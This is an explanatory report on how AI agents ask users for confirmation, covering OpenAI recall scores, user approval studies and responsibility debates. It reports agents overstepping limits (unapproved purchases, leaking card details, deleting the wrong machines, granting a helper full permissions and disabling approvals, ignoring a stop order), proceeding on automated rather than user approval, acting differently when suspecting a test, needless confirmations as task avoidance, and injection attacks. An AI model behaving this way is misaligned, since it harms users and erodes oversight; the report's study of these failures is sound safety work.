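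Some agents need the user's computer to stay on while the user is away. Claude's built-in browser, which Anthropic offers for longer tasks in its Cowork feature, is part of the desktop app. According to Anthropic, the app must be open and online for Claude to use the browser, although the session runs in the cloud. If a user closes their laptop and leaves, the web part of a task may not get done, so the agent should warn them about this when they set up the task.

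### Reaching the user, and what happens without an answer

OpenAI's products use several channels to reach the user. The cloud browser asks for confirmation in the conversation. Dots can follow up through ChatGPT, text message, email and Slack, but the system card doesn't specify which of these channels accept approval for an action. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it promised a phone notification at the end of a task. A notification matters more when the agent has stopped to ask something, because the task can't finish until the user responds.

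The channels aren't equally secure. Someone who has broken into a user's email could approve a request sent there, and a scammer could imitate the agent's messages to collect passwords. A text message reply is probably secure enough for moving a meeting to another day. For a payment or a permanent deletion, the message should only tell the user that a request is waiting, and the user should approve it in the app. Wallet's face or fingerprint check further protects purchases.

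If the user doesn't answer, the cloud browser stays paused. This is safer than treating silence as consent, but OpenAI's help page gives no time limit, and the appendix on dots doesn't cover unanswered requests. A user who returns on Monday to a request from Friday can't tell from either document whether it is still valid or whether the agent has rechecked the details.

A confirmation policy should set how long the agent waits for an answer, and the right waiting time depends on the action. A request to buy concert tickets may be out of date within ten minutes, when the seller releases the seats. A request to delete old newsletters can wait a week without harm. One reminder before a request expires is reasonable, but several reminders about a trivial matter would encourage the user to approve it just to make them stop. When a request expires, the agent should cancel anything it has reserved,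 if it can do so for free, and leave the user a note about what it did and didn't do.

An agent should also be careful when the user answers late, because the approval doesn't cover a price that has risen since the agent asked. If the agent asks at two o'clock whether to book a flight and the user says yes at five, the agent should check the fare again before paying.

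## Testing whether the agent asks when it should

Developers measure how reliably an agent asks for confirmation by its confirmation recall, which is the share of test cases requiring confirmation in which the agent asks. For example, if 200 test tasks each lead to an action that needs approval, and the agent asks before 184 of those actions, its recall is 92%.

To test whether an agent asks when it should, a developer needs a policy on which actions need confirmation, tasks that lead to actions the policy covers, and a way to check whether the agent asked before it acted. The score measures only how well the agent follows the policy, so an agent could score 100% even if the policy is poor, for example because it omits bank transfers.

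### OpenAI's scores since 2025

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks across the 20 categories of its policy on risky actions. Average recall was 92%, so if every task counted equally, Operator went ahead without asking in about 49 of them. Recall in some categories could have been well below that average. Each category also had only about 30 tasks, so an agent that asked every time in one category's test might still miss nearly one in ten such cases in later use.

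In July 2025, OpenAI reported 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, compared with 90.8% for Operator's original model and 92.1% for its later one. These differences are too small to mean much, since chance could move a score on 607 tasks by about two points either way. OpenAI considered the 91.0% an underestimate because, it said, many of the failures were false negatives, presumably cases where the agent had asked and the grading missed it. ChatGPT agent did much better on what OpenAI called critical actions, so most of its misses must have involved less serious ones. It asked before 99.9% of high-stakes communications and before every financial transaction and change to permissions, such as those on a shared document.

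OpenAI changed both the training and the test in March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Earlier models had learned a single confirmation policy during training. GPT-5.4 learned to follow the policy in its instructions, so OpenAI can now correct a rule without retraining the model. OpenAI also improved the test and ran some older models on the new version for comparison. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) report further scores. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, of which Sol is the most capable and Luna the cheapest.

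| Test | Model | Payments | High-stakes messages | Overall or general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | – | – | 92% |
| July 2025 | Operator, original model | – | – | 90.8% |
| July 2025 | Operator, later model | – | – | 92.1% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 100.0% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| 2026 version | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 2026 version | GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
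| 2026 version | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 2026 version | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| 2026 version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| 2026 version | GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| 2026 version | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The rise from 91% to 94% between ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.4 may come entirely from the change of test. The 2026 tables don't define the score, but it is probably still recall, because the kinds of action closely match those in the older test.

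In the 2026 version, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 had about the same general score, so the new training made the policy easier to change without making the model ask more reliably. The remaining 6% may be cases where it is debatable whether the agent should ask, or grading errors like those OpenAI noticed in 2025. If so, no model could reach 100%, and a developer would learn more by reading the failures than by training the next model to avoid them.

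The payment score fell from 100% for GPT-5.5 to 98% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna, the smallest of the three, still scored 100%, which suggests that chance played a part. At 98%, someone whose agent made one purchase a week would see about one unapproved purchase a year. OpenAI rounds to the nearest whole percentage point, so a model that scores 100% could still fail to ask before one payment in 200.

OpenAI wrote the policy, the tasks and the grading for all of these scores. Other developers' published results often measure something else. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* reports results on Online Mind2Web and WebVoyager, which test whether an agent can complete tasks on websites. An agent could do well on both without ever asking for permission. Anthropic's figures for Claude in Chrome measure how often attacks succeed, so they can't be compared with confirmation recall.

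#### Recall for refusals

OpenAI has also measured refusal recall, the share of prohibited tasks that the agent refuses. When it launched Operator, it reported 94% recall on artificially generated examples of high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions. In OpenAI's later test of financial tasks, ChatGPT agent scored the 89% mentioned earlier, while the two Operator models scored 92% and 98%. It is unclear why the newer product did worse.

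If ChatGPT agent attempted the other 11% of transfers and asked before 91% of those, about one transfer in 100 would go ahead without the agent asking. If it asked every time, matching its 100% score on financial transactions, none would. Both calculations assume that failures to refuse and failures to ask are independent. In practice, an agent that doesn't recognise a page as a bank transfer may neither refuse nor ask.

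### From recall to harm

Recall makes it possible to estimate how many serious errors will get through:

> serious errors left = serious errors × (1 − recall × share of errors that users catch)

For example, Operator's model made five serious errors in OpenAI's 100-task test. With recall of 92%, the agent asks about 4.6 of the five. If users catch every error they are asked about, 0.4 remain. If they catch half, 2.7 remain. The table gives the errors left per 100 tasks for other combinations.

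| Recall | Users catch all | Users catch three quarters | Users catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.40 | 1.55 | 2.70 |
| 94% | 0.30 | 1.48 | 2.65 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

Once recall is above 90%, designers can prevent more errors by helping users notice them than by raising recall further. If users catch half of the errors they are asked about, raising recall from 92% to 100% would prevent only 0.2 more errors per 100 tasks. Clearer requests that helped users catch three quarters would prevent 1.15 more, even with recall still at 92%.

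To reach OpenAI's estimate of a 90% reduction in risk, users would have to catch 98% of the errors they are asked about. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people rejected 45% to 76% of unsafe requests. At those rates, between 1.5 and 2.9 of the five errors would remain. The experiment is only a rough guide because participants were checking for broken instructions, which may be harder to spot than the wrong meal in a food order.

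The formula assumes, among other things, that every serious error involves an action the policy covers. Operator's policy covered deleting calendar events, but it may not have covered setting a medication reminder, which was one of the five errors.

The formula also assumes that the agent is as likely to ask when it is making a mistake as when it isn't. This is probably optimistic, because an agent that mistakes a "Buy now" button for a link to the product details has no reason to ask before clicking it.

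Users may pay less attention as the agent asks more questions, and so catch a smaller share of errors. A developer who increases recall by making the agent ask about everything could let more errors through. For instance, if recall rose from 92% to 100% but users caught 60% of the errors they were asked about instead of 75%, the number getting through would rise from 1.55 to 2 out of every 5.

Finally, the formula gives every error the same weight. A better method would do the calculation separately for each type of action, such as payments, messages and deletions, and multiply each result by the likely harm from an error. OpenAI's high scores on payments would then strongly affect the estimate of financial losses, but they would not offset the two cases in which Operator's model wrongly removed email labels in bulk.

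### Counting needless questions

An agent that asks before every click has a confirmation recall of 100%. A test therefore also needs to include cases where the agent should carry on without asking, and to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of those cases in which it asks anyway.

The false-alarm rate has to be very low because most actions are harmless. Suppose ordering a pair of shoes takes 40 actions, of which two need approval. If the agent asks unnecessarily before 5% of the other 38, the user gets about two needless questions, roughly as many as the necessary ones. At 1%, the user gets one needless question in about every three orders, which is probably tolerable.

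The confirmation tables for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 have no row for harmless actions, so they don't show how many needless questions a model asked to reach 94%.

OpenAI did publish a comparable figure for refusals in ordinary conversation. On the company's standard test, Operator and GPT-4o, the chat model Operator was built on, both avoided unsafe answers 100% of the time. On avoiding excessive refusals, GPT-4o scored 90% and Operator only 55%, a difference that measuring only unsafe answers would have missed. OpenAI had deliberately made Operator's refusals especially cautious for its first release.

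#### Why OpenAI treats needless confirmations as deceptive

Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI checked whether the model asked for needless confirmations in ChatGPT conversations. It took conversations that resembled recent use of GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. OpenAI included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it looked for because its earlier research had found it in GPT-5.1 Thinking. It used the results mainly to check that nothing had become much worse. The results cover conversations in general, so they don't show how often an agent working in a browser asks for confirmation needlessly.

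The definition OpenAI gave in July 2026 helps explain why a polite question can be called "deceptive". It describes the behaviour as a way of avoiding the task. The agent asks for permission when it could already do the work, and neither a policy nor any ambiguity requires it to wait. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three attached reports and the agent replies, "I have everything I need. Shall I begin?" The reply wrongly suggests that the agent needs the user's answer before it can start.

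Whether a question is needless depends on the confirmation policy. An agent that asks before typing the user's address into a form is following OpenAI's rules for developers, but under a policy that let it enter addresses freely, the same question could count as task avoidance. A developer who relaxes the policy should also update the test for needless questions.

OpenAI also tested whether a second model could detect needless confirmations by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. This test measures how easy the behaviour is to detect, not how often it happens. An agent that constantly asks needless questions could still do well on it if its reasoning shows why it asks them.

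### Actions that nobody approved

The best-known case of an agent failing to ask for confirmation happened within weeks of Operator's release. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31, including fees, without asking him. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had failed and said it would improve them.

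A failure like this is unsurprising at 92% recall. If users asked Operator to make 1,000 purchases a day and it missed 8% of the confirmations, 80 purchases would go through unapproved. Even at 99.9% recall, one would go through unapproved each day. A single incident therefore can't show whether OpenAI's figure was wrong.

The egg purchase does reveal a mistake that a simple test could miss. Fowler had asked for information, and Operator bought the eggs. If every test task is to buy something, the test can't detect an agent that buys when the user only asked about prices. OpenAI found a similar problem in newer models when it compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on its own employees' coding tasks. GPT-5.5 was more likely to take action when the user was only asking questions, though nearly all the misbehaviour OpenAI found was minor.

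In another reported incident, ChatGPT agent emailed a user's card details to a stranger, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before sending an email. OpenAI had also tested whether the agent would share sensitive data by mistake, but only by hand on eight risky tasks. The agent passed all eight, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 31%, so the result was weak evidence that such leaks would be rare.

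A good test should check whether the agent asked and whether its request included the facts the user needed, especially when the agent is about to send personal data. If the agent asked "Shall I send this email?" without mentioning the card details in it, a recall test would count the question as a success.

Coding agents provide more detailed examples because OpenAI monitors how its own staff use them. In one case from OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote computers, numbered 1, 2 and 3. It couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose numbers 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It later reported that some unsaved work might have been lost. A browsing agent could make the same mistake with emails, calendar entries or hotel bookings that have similar names.

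OpenAI found a more worrying example when it simulated how GPT-6 Astra would handle coding tasks from its staff. A user had asked for a helper that would run automatically every hour, fix failing tests and merge the changes under certain conditions. GPT-6 Astra gave the helper every permission available in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. Because GPT-6 Astra didn't ask first, the helper could have taken many actions that nobody approved. Serious cases were rare, with 34 flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, changes to an agent's own permissions, or to those of another agent, deserve a separate category in any confirmation test.

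### Measuring what happens

A developer can also let an agent finish a task and check whether it caused harm. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. OpenAI made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. It ran the models with and without a written confirmation policy in their instructions.

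| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

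The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. It made much less difference to GPT-6 Astra, which already had a lower overall rate without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol had with it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the model may already have learned much of what the policy contains. For developers using GPT-6 Astra, a written policy seems most useful for purchases and does little to prevent data leaks.

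GPT-5.6 Sol had 98% recall on payments in OpenAI's confirmation test, but it made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4% here, even with the policy. The two tests measure different things, and the tasks here were designed to cause mistakes. But real websites can be confusing too, so a designer shouldn't read 98% as the chance that a user will be asked before any given payment.

An agent can score well on an outcome test by asking about everything or abandoning the task, since both avoid harm. A useful report would therefore give the rate of harm alongside the number of questions per task and the share of tasks completed.

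Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In the simulated coding tasks, signs that the model thought it was being evaluated appeared in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed these signs, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some reassurance, although a model might suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

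### What outside testers have found

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recognise what an action will do, a skill that confirmation depends on. Their dataset, *WebGuard*, contains 4,939 actions from 193 websites that people labelled as safe, low risk or high risk. Even the leading models they tried identified fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Special training raised a small model's recall on those actions from 20% to 76%. Today's models would probably do much better, but the low scores suggest that the 92% Operator achieved on OpenAI's own tasks may not have carried over to unfamiliar websites.

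The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a different problem in GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to the institute's findings, which OpenAI published, the model often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%). But it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), and in some of these cases its reasoning identified the messages as automated.

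These were hacking exercises, and the model sometimes recognised that they were simulated, but the lesson for testing also applies to browsing agents. A test that checks only whether the agent asked would have counted these cases as successes. Tests should also check that the agent waited for an answer, that the answer came from the user, and that the agent obeyed a "no". These checks are especially important for agents that work in the background, because an out-of-office reply or a delivery receipt could arrive in the same channel as the user's approval.

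Explicit limits helped. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, GPT-6 Astra acted maliciously in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. For an ordinary user, "compare prices but don't buy anything" is probably a safer instruction than "compare prices", even if the agent should treat them the same way.

The security company Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions could get models to take harmful actions, including unauthorised payments. It used 1,810 attacks on agents that wrote code, used other software tools or operated a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Confirmation tests should include some such attacks, since an agent that reliably asks on ordinary pages may stop asking when it reads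 on a page that the user has already agreed.

### Designing a confirmation test

A developer can build many test tasks in pairs that differ in only one detail. "Find the cheapest eggs" and "Buy the cheapest eggs" can use the same simulated shop. The agent should report a price and stop in the first task, but ask before placing the order in the second. A request to delete three named files can appear once with all the files present and once with similar files in their place. An agent that asks every time will fail the harmless task in some pairs, and one that never asks will fail the other task.

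The number of test cases should depend on the possible harm. To be reasonably confident that an agent fails to ask before fewer than 1% of payments, a developer needs about 300 varied payment tasks in which it always asks. Thirty tasks are enough to reveal a serious weakness, but not to show that an agent can be trusted with someone's bank card. The developer should repeat the test whenever the model, the policy or the surrounding software changes, because any of these can affect when the agent asks.

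## How users respond to being asked

A confirmation request only prevents harm if the user reads it and refuses when something is wrong. Users may approve without reading, or may already have turned the requests off. Early users complained about too much supervision and about too few questions, and some complained about both.

### Irritation at having to supervise

Futurism quoted one of Operator's first users, who wrote on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT Pro subscribers that the agent was "simply too slow". The user was also annoyed that Operator didn't ask for help when it clearly needed some. Futurism compared using Operator to supervising a grandparent trying out Facebook and email. Much of this irritation came from having to wait beside a slow agent in case it asked something, so faster agents that can notify the user by phone should cause less of it.

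Users of coding agents, which ask far more often, complain about being asked. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories about its coding agent Claude Code, quotes an engineer named Kai: "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." Anthropic chose these stories to promote an alternative to manual approval, so they aren't a fair sample. But even Kai goes back to checking each step when Claude Code reviews other people's work for him.

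Questions about what the user wants seem to bother people less than requests to check the agent's work. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a large technology company tried Microsoft's Magentic-UI prototype. Six liked its clarifying questions or wanted more, and two wanted the questions grouped into a single interruption. One participant suggested that a restaurant search should begin by asking about budget and diet.

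Four participants also wanted to answer an approval request by suggesting an alternative, because they found accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestion too limiting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners who use agents, similarly recommends letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. That distinction would help shoppers too. Someone who refuses to order shoes from one shop may want the same pair from another, or may have decided not to buy any, and the agent can't tell which from a plain "no".

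### Unease when the agent asks too little

Eric Hal Schwartz reviewed Claude in Chrome in TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension* and was pleased with most of what it did. It sorted nearly 900 loose documents and spreadsheets into folders and set aside any it was unsure about. He then recorded himself checking his points in several reward programmes, and Claude repeated the routine unsupervised, including entering the passwords. This made him uneasy because he wasn't watching the whole time. He wrote, "I might not even know I've been logged into an account".

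Schwartz acknowledged that Claude had asked for permissions when the routine started, but he was uncomfortable with how much they covered. Being asked again at each login might have irritated him, so a list of the accounts Claude had entered would probably have been better.

Other users may expect a question and not get one. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, which acts through connectors, created an email draft without asking even though they had chosen the setting "Needs approval". Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but users who choose "Needs approval" can reasonably expect to be asked.

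The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent opened Gmail freely. OpenAI's published rules require confirmation before the agent sends an email, but not before it reads one, so this may not have been a malfunction, though a user who doesn't know the rules can't tell whether it was.

Incidents such as Operator's unapproved egg purchase make the unease easier to justify. Yan recounts a worse one, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

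### Why a high approval rate is hard to interpret

Most of the data on how people answer permission requests comes from coding agents. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex. Commenting on the 93% figure, Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* argued that we should stop pretending human review works as designed.

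The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 would cause harm. A careful user might refuse those 10 and another 20 that are harmless but unwanted. A careless user might refuse 30 at random, which on average would stop only 0.3 of the harmful ones. Both users would approve 97% of the requests.

Some evidence suggests that most requests should be approved. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a second model can review requests in the user's place, and it approves about 99% of them. Other evidence suggests that users are careless, or at least pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, but only 3% of its requests to take an individual action. However, plans involve taste as well as safety, so users may be rejecting them to get better ones.

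The rise from 93% to 97% is also inconclusive. Claude may have made fewer bad requests, users may have become less careful, or Anthropic may have measured a different group of users. Salerno and colleagues advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. An agent that stopped asking about purchases after 20 approvals in a row might therefore be relying on habitual approvals that the user never intended as permission to stop asking.

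#### How experience changes the pattern

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt more often. Blockchain News reports that new users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions, and that interruptions rose with experience from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

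Experienced users seem to stop checking each step and instead step in when something looks wrong. But Anthropic notes, in a passage that The Greek Courier reposted in 2026, that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the change may be people setting the product up the way they had always wanted it. People who stay for 750 sessions are also likely to be unusually satisfied with the agent, and may have trusted it more from the beginning.

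This way of supervising suits programming better than shopping. A programmer can often interrupt an agent halfway through a bad edit and restore the earlier version of the file, but someone who interrupts a browsing agent just after it has placed an order or sent an email is too late to prevent the action.

#### How far the coding data carries over

Coding agents ask for permission much more often than browsing agents. Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, whereas ordering shoes through a browsing agent might require two. The commands that coding agents ask users to approve are also harder to understand than a question such as "Pay 89 euros to this shop?"

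Both differences suggest that people will pay more attention to a browsing agent's requests. On the other hand, many programmers can read the commands and know that an agent can do damage, while a person using an agent to book a holiday may assume that the company has dealt with the risks. The coding figures are good evidence that people approve frequent, obscure requests without checking them, but much weaker evidence about how people respond when an agent asks one clear question a day. As people leave browsing agents running for longer, though, the number of questions may grow closer to what programmers face.

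### Ways round the questions

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe how people responded to frequent approval requests in Codex. Some avoided the requests by switching to Full Access mode, in which the software around the model no longer blocks anything. Others wrote standing permissions that were far too broad. People also approved commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lacked expertise, were tired of reviewing, or both.

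The broad permissions are especially risky because they look limited. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python", which comes close to allowing everything because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. One person's settings always allowed a command that launched a second copy of Codex with the safeguards turned off.

Anthropic found the same habit on a larger scale. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% had rules like the one for Python, which in practice allow nearly as much. 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. These choices also make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret, because it leaves out every action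 that users had already exempted from review.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. According to the study, these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. The study collected only mishaps, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to one.

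Someone using a browsing agent could make a similar mistake by allowing every action on a shop's website to avoid questions about searching and filtering. That permission would also cover checkout. If a product offers only "ask every time" and "never ask", some people will choose "never ask" even though they would have been happy for the agent to ask only before payment.

OpenAI's staff summarise the problem as "Approval friction harms security". This is true when the questions are frequent and mostly pointless, as in their examples. It is a weaker argument against asking before a large payment, because most people rarely make one and the few extra seconds are easy to justify.

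### Whether users notice a wrong action

To test whether people read what they approve, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through the session, replaced an ordinary permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since about five in six testers missed the danger even near the start. Asking fewer questions would help prevent the decline, but it wouldn't by itself make people notice dangerous commands early in a session.

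Anthropic published the study when it announced that automatic approval would become the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users, because they weren't working on their own projects. But the sample was large, and the dangerous command did test their attention, since they didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring.

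Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested 303 people with agents that an attacker had compromised. Each person completed three of nine simulated tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or booking a trip. In the trip task, the agent inflated one company's price to steer the user towards another. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. With a warning shown once at the start, 8.6% had noticed something. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the task when the output looked suspicious raised it to 25.0%.

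Even with the interrupting alert, three quarters of people noticed nothing. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of numbers for the size of the groups, so the exact differences between the warnings are uncertain. Technical expertise didn't help. With the basic warning, 6.8% of experts noticed a problem, compared with 9.6% of other users. That difference is only a few people, though Li and colleagues suggest that experts were more vulnerable. The study measured whether people noticed a manipulation, which is harder than refusing a request in which the agent openly states what it will do.

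People do better when the request describes an everyday action. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to approve every action refused most of the unassigned ones but approved 94% of those the tasks required. Their answers also varied sensibly, with only 21% letting the agent post publicly that they were travelling and 88% letting it call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding the airport call, which many people may have welcomed, they refused 68% of the unassigned actions.

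The results in the table below give a sense of the range, but they aren't directly comparable because each study used its own tasks and definition of success.

| Study | People and task | Share who caught the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 303 people working with compromised agents | 8.6% to 25.0% noticed something, depending on the warning |
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers shown one dangerous coding command | 13.6% rejected it |
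| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | 12 people checking answers from a computer-use agent | Identified 39% to 65% of wrong answers, depending on the display |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 people judging requests, half of which broke the user's instructions | Rejected 45% to 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the detail shown |
| Yan | 34 people approving every action in a simulated day | Refused 60% of actions outside the assigned tasks |

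Participants rejected wrong requests much more often in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan, where such requests were common, than in Anthropic's, where testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main risk when violations are rare, as they are in normal use. Real users are therefore likely to be less attentive than the participants behind the 60% and 76% figures, although they should still catch a plainly worded request to spend money more often than an obscure command.

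How much asking improves safety depends heavily on how often users catch the errors they are asked about. Consider an agent that would make five serious errors in 100 tasks and asks about 92% of them, matching Operator's recall. If users caught 60% of the errors they were asked about, 2.2 of the five would remain. If they caught 13.6%, 4.4 would remain, so asking would hardly help.

#### Errors that the agent's account hides

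Some mistakes are hard to catch because the agent's account of its work looks reasonable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it guessed, and only three of those six participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

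In a food order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two. A confirmation request based on the log would have repeated the mistake.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested a different source of error: websites designed to manipulate their visitors. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could pause the recording or skip the rest of the task if they disagreed with the agent. Supervision helped overall. For example, people avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time when supervising Operator, compared with 33% when working alone. Of the 16 kinds of manipulation, results improved for 10, stayed the same for four that everyone had already avoided, and got worse for two.

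Participants often succeeded without recognising the manipulation. They stopped the task because Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. They also tended to look only at what Operator had selected, and one said of the products it passed over, "I did not even see other ones". But participants almost always examined the action when Operator explicitly asked them to confirm it, though they knew researchers were watching.

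### Who is responsible after a "yes"

Critics argue that confirmation lets developers shift responsibility to users. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* describes a "responsibility vacuum" in which neither users, developers nor the companies that deploy agents reliably take responsibility for unsafe actions. It argues that without clear rules, responsibility falls on users, who are least able to manage the risk. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* also criticizes OpenAI for telling ChatGPT agent users "you're always in control" while leaving them to weigh the risks when deciding what information to give the agent.

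Developers reply that confirmation preserves the user's control. A user can refuse a payment, interrupt a task or log the agent out of a website, and a product that acted without asking would take away those decisions, which many users want to keep. One participant who supervised Operator didn't want its help with shopping at all, "Because it's my money. I'm so cheap".

The critics still want agents to ask for confirmation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* recommends that people keep control of high-stakes actions such as disclosing personal data and accepting legal terms. The disagreement is about whether clicking "approve" should determine who bears the loss. Anthropic warns that users remain responsible for purchases Claude makes on their behalf, which comes close to saying that it should in those cases.

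The case for holding users responsible depends on whether they had a fair chance to notice the problem, and the evidence suggests they often didn't. Michael and Roesner argue that frequent approval requests can create the "appearance" of control while users have little say over how the agent enforces their choices. Yan's results support this worry. Participants reported similarly high control under all three designs she tested, even though one blocked considerably fewer unassigned actions, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a user is protected.

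Anthropic has also moved closer to the critics' position. In August 2026, it wrote that permission requests in its coding agent place "the review burden on users" and make it more likely that something important slips through. It was arguing for automatic review, which reduces how many decisions users make but doesn't establish who bears the consequences when the reviewing model is wrong.

Salerno and colleagues distinguish between what an agent is allowed to do and what the user intended. An approval is good evidence of permission but weaker evidence of intent. For example, a user who agreed to Operator's vague request to delete some labelled emails allowed the deletion but may not have intended to lose a message about a team meeting.

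*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* proposes assigning responsibility in advance, keeping a log of incidents, and giving users a way to seek redress. A reasonable rule would make the developer responsible for losses when the request was wrong or left out something important, and the user responsible for a choice the request described accurately. For a 400-euro concert ticket, the developer would bear the loss if the request gave the wrong date, and the user would bear it if the date was right but they had forgotten another engagement. To apply this rule, the product would have to keep an exact copy of what the user saw before approving and a record of what the agent then did.

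## Letting users, developers and employers change the defaults

People who tire of confirmation questions often turn them all off, so a product needs less drastic ways to adjust how often its agent asks. OpenAI's early computer-use models allowed little adjustment because each learned a single confirmation policy in training. OpenAI changed this design with GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

### From a trained-in policy to a written one

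GPT-5.4 follows the confirmation policy in its instructions. OpenAI's instructions contain its rules for high-risk actions, and a developer who builds a product on the model can add another policy. If the two conflict, the model should follow OpenAI's rules, because OpenAI trains its models to put its own instructions above a developer's.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4, it told developers that they could now adapt the confirmation policy to "different levels of risk tolerance". With earlier models, agents asked for confirmation at the points OpenAI had chosen for everyone. Now a travel company building an agent to book business trips might let it log in to hotel sites and enter travellers' names without asking, but require confirmation for any room above 300 euros.

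It is less clear whether the agent could book a 250-euro room without asking. The system card doesn't list the high-risk actions that OpenAI's own rules cover. The OpenAI developer guide recommends confirming every financial transaction, but it offers its sample rules for developers to adapt. A developer who wanted to waive confirmation for small payments would have to test whether the agent would then proceed without asking.

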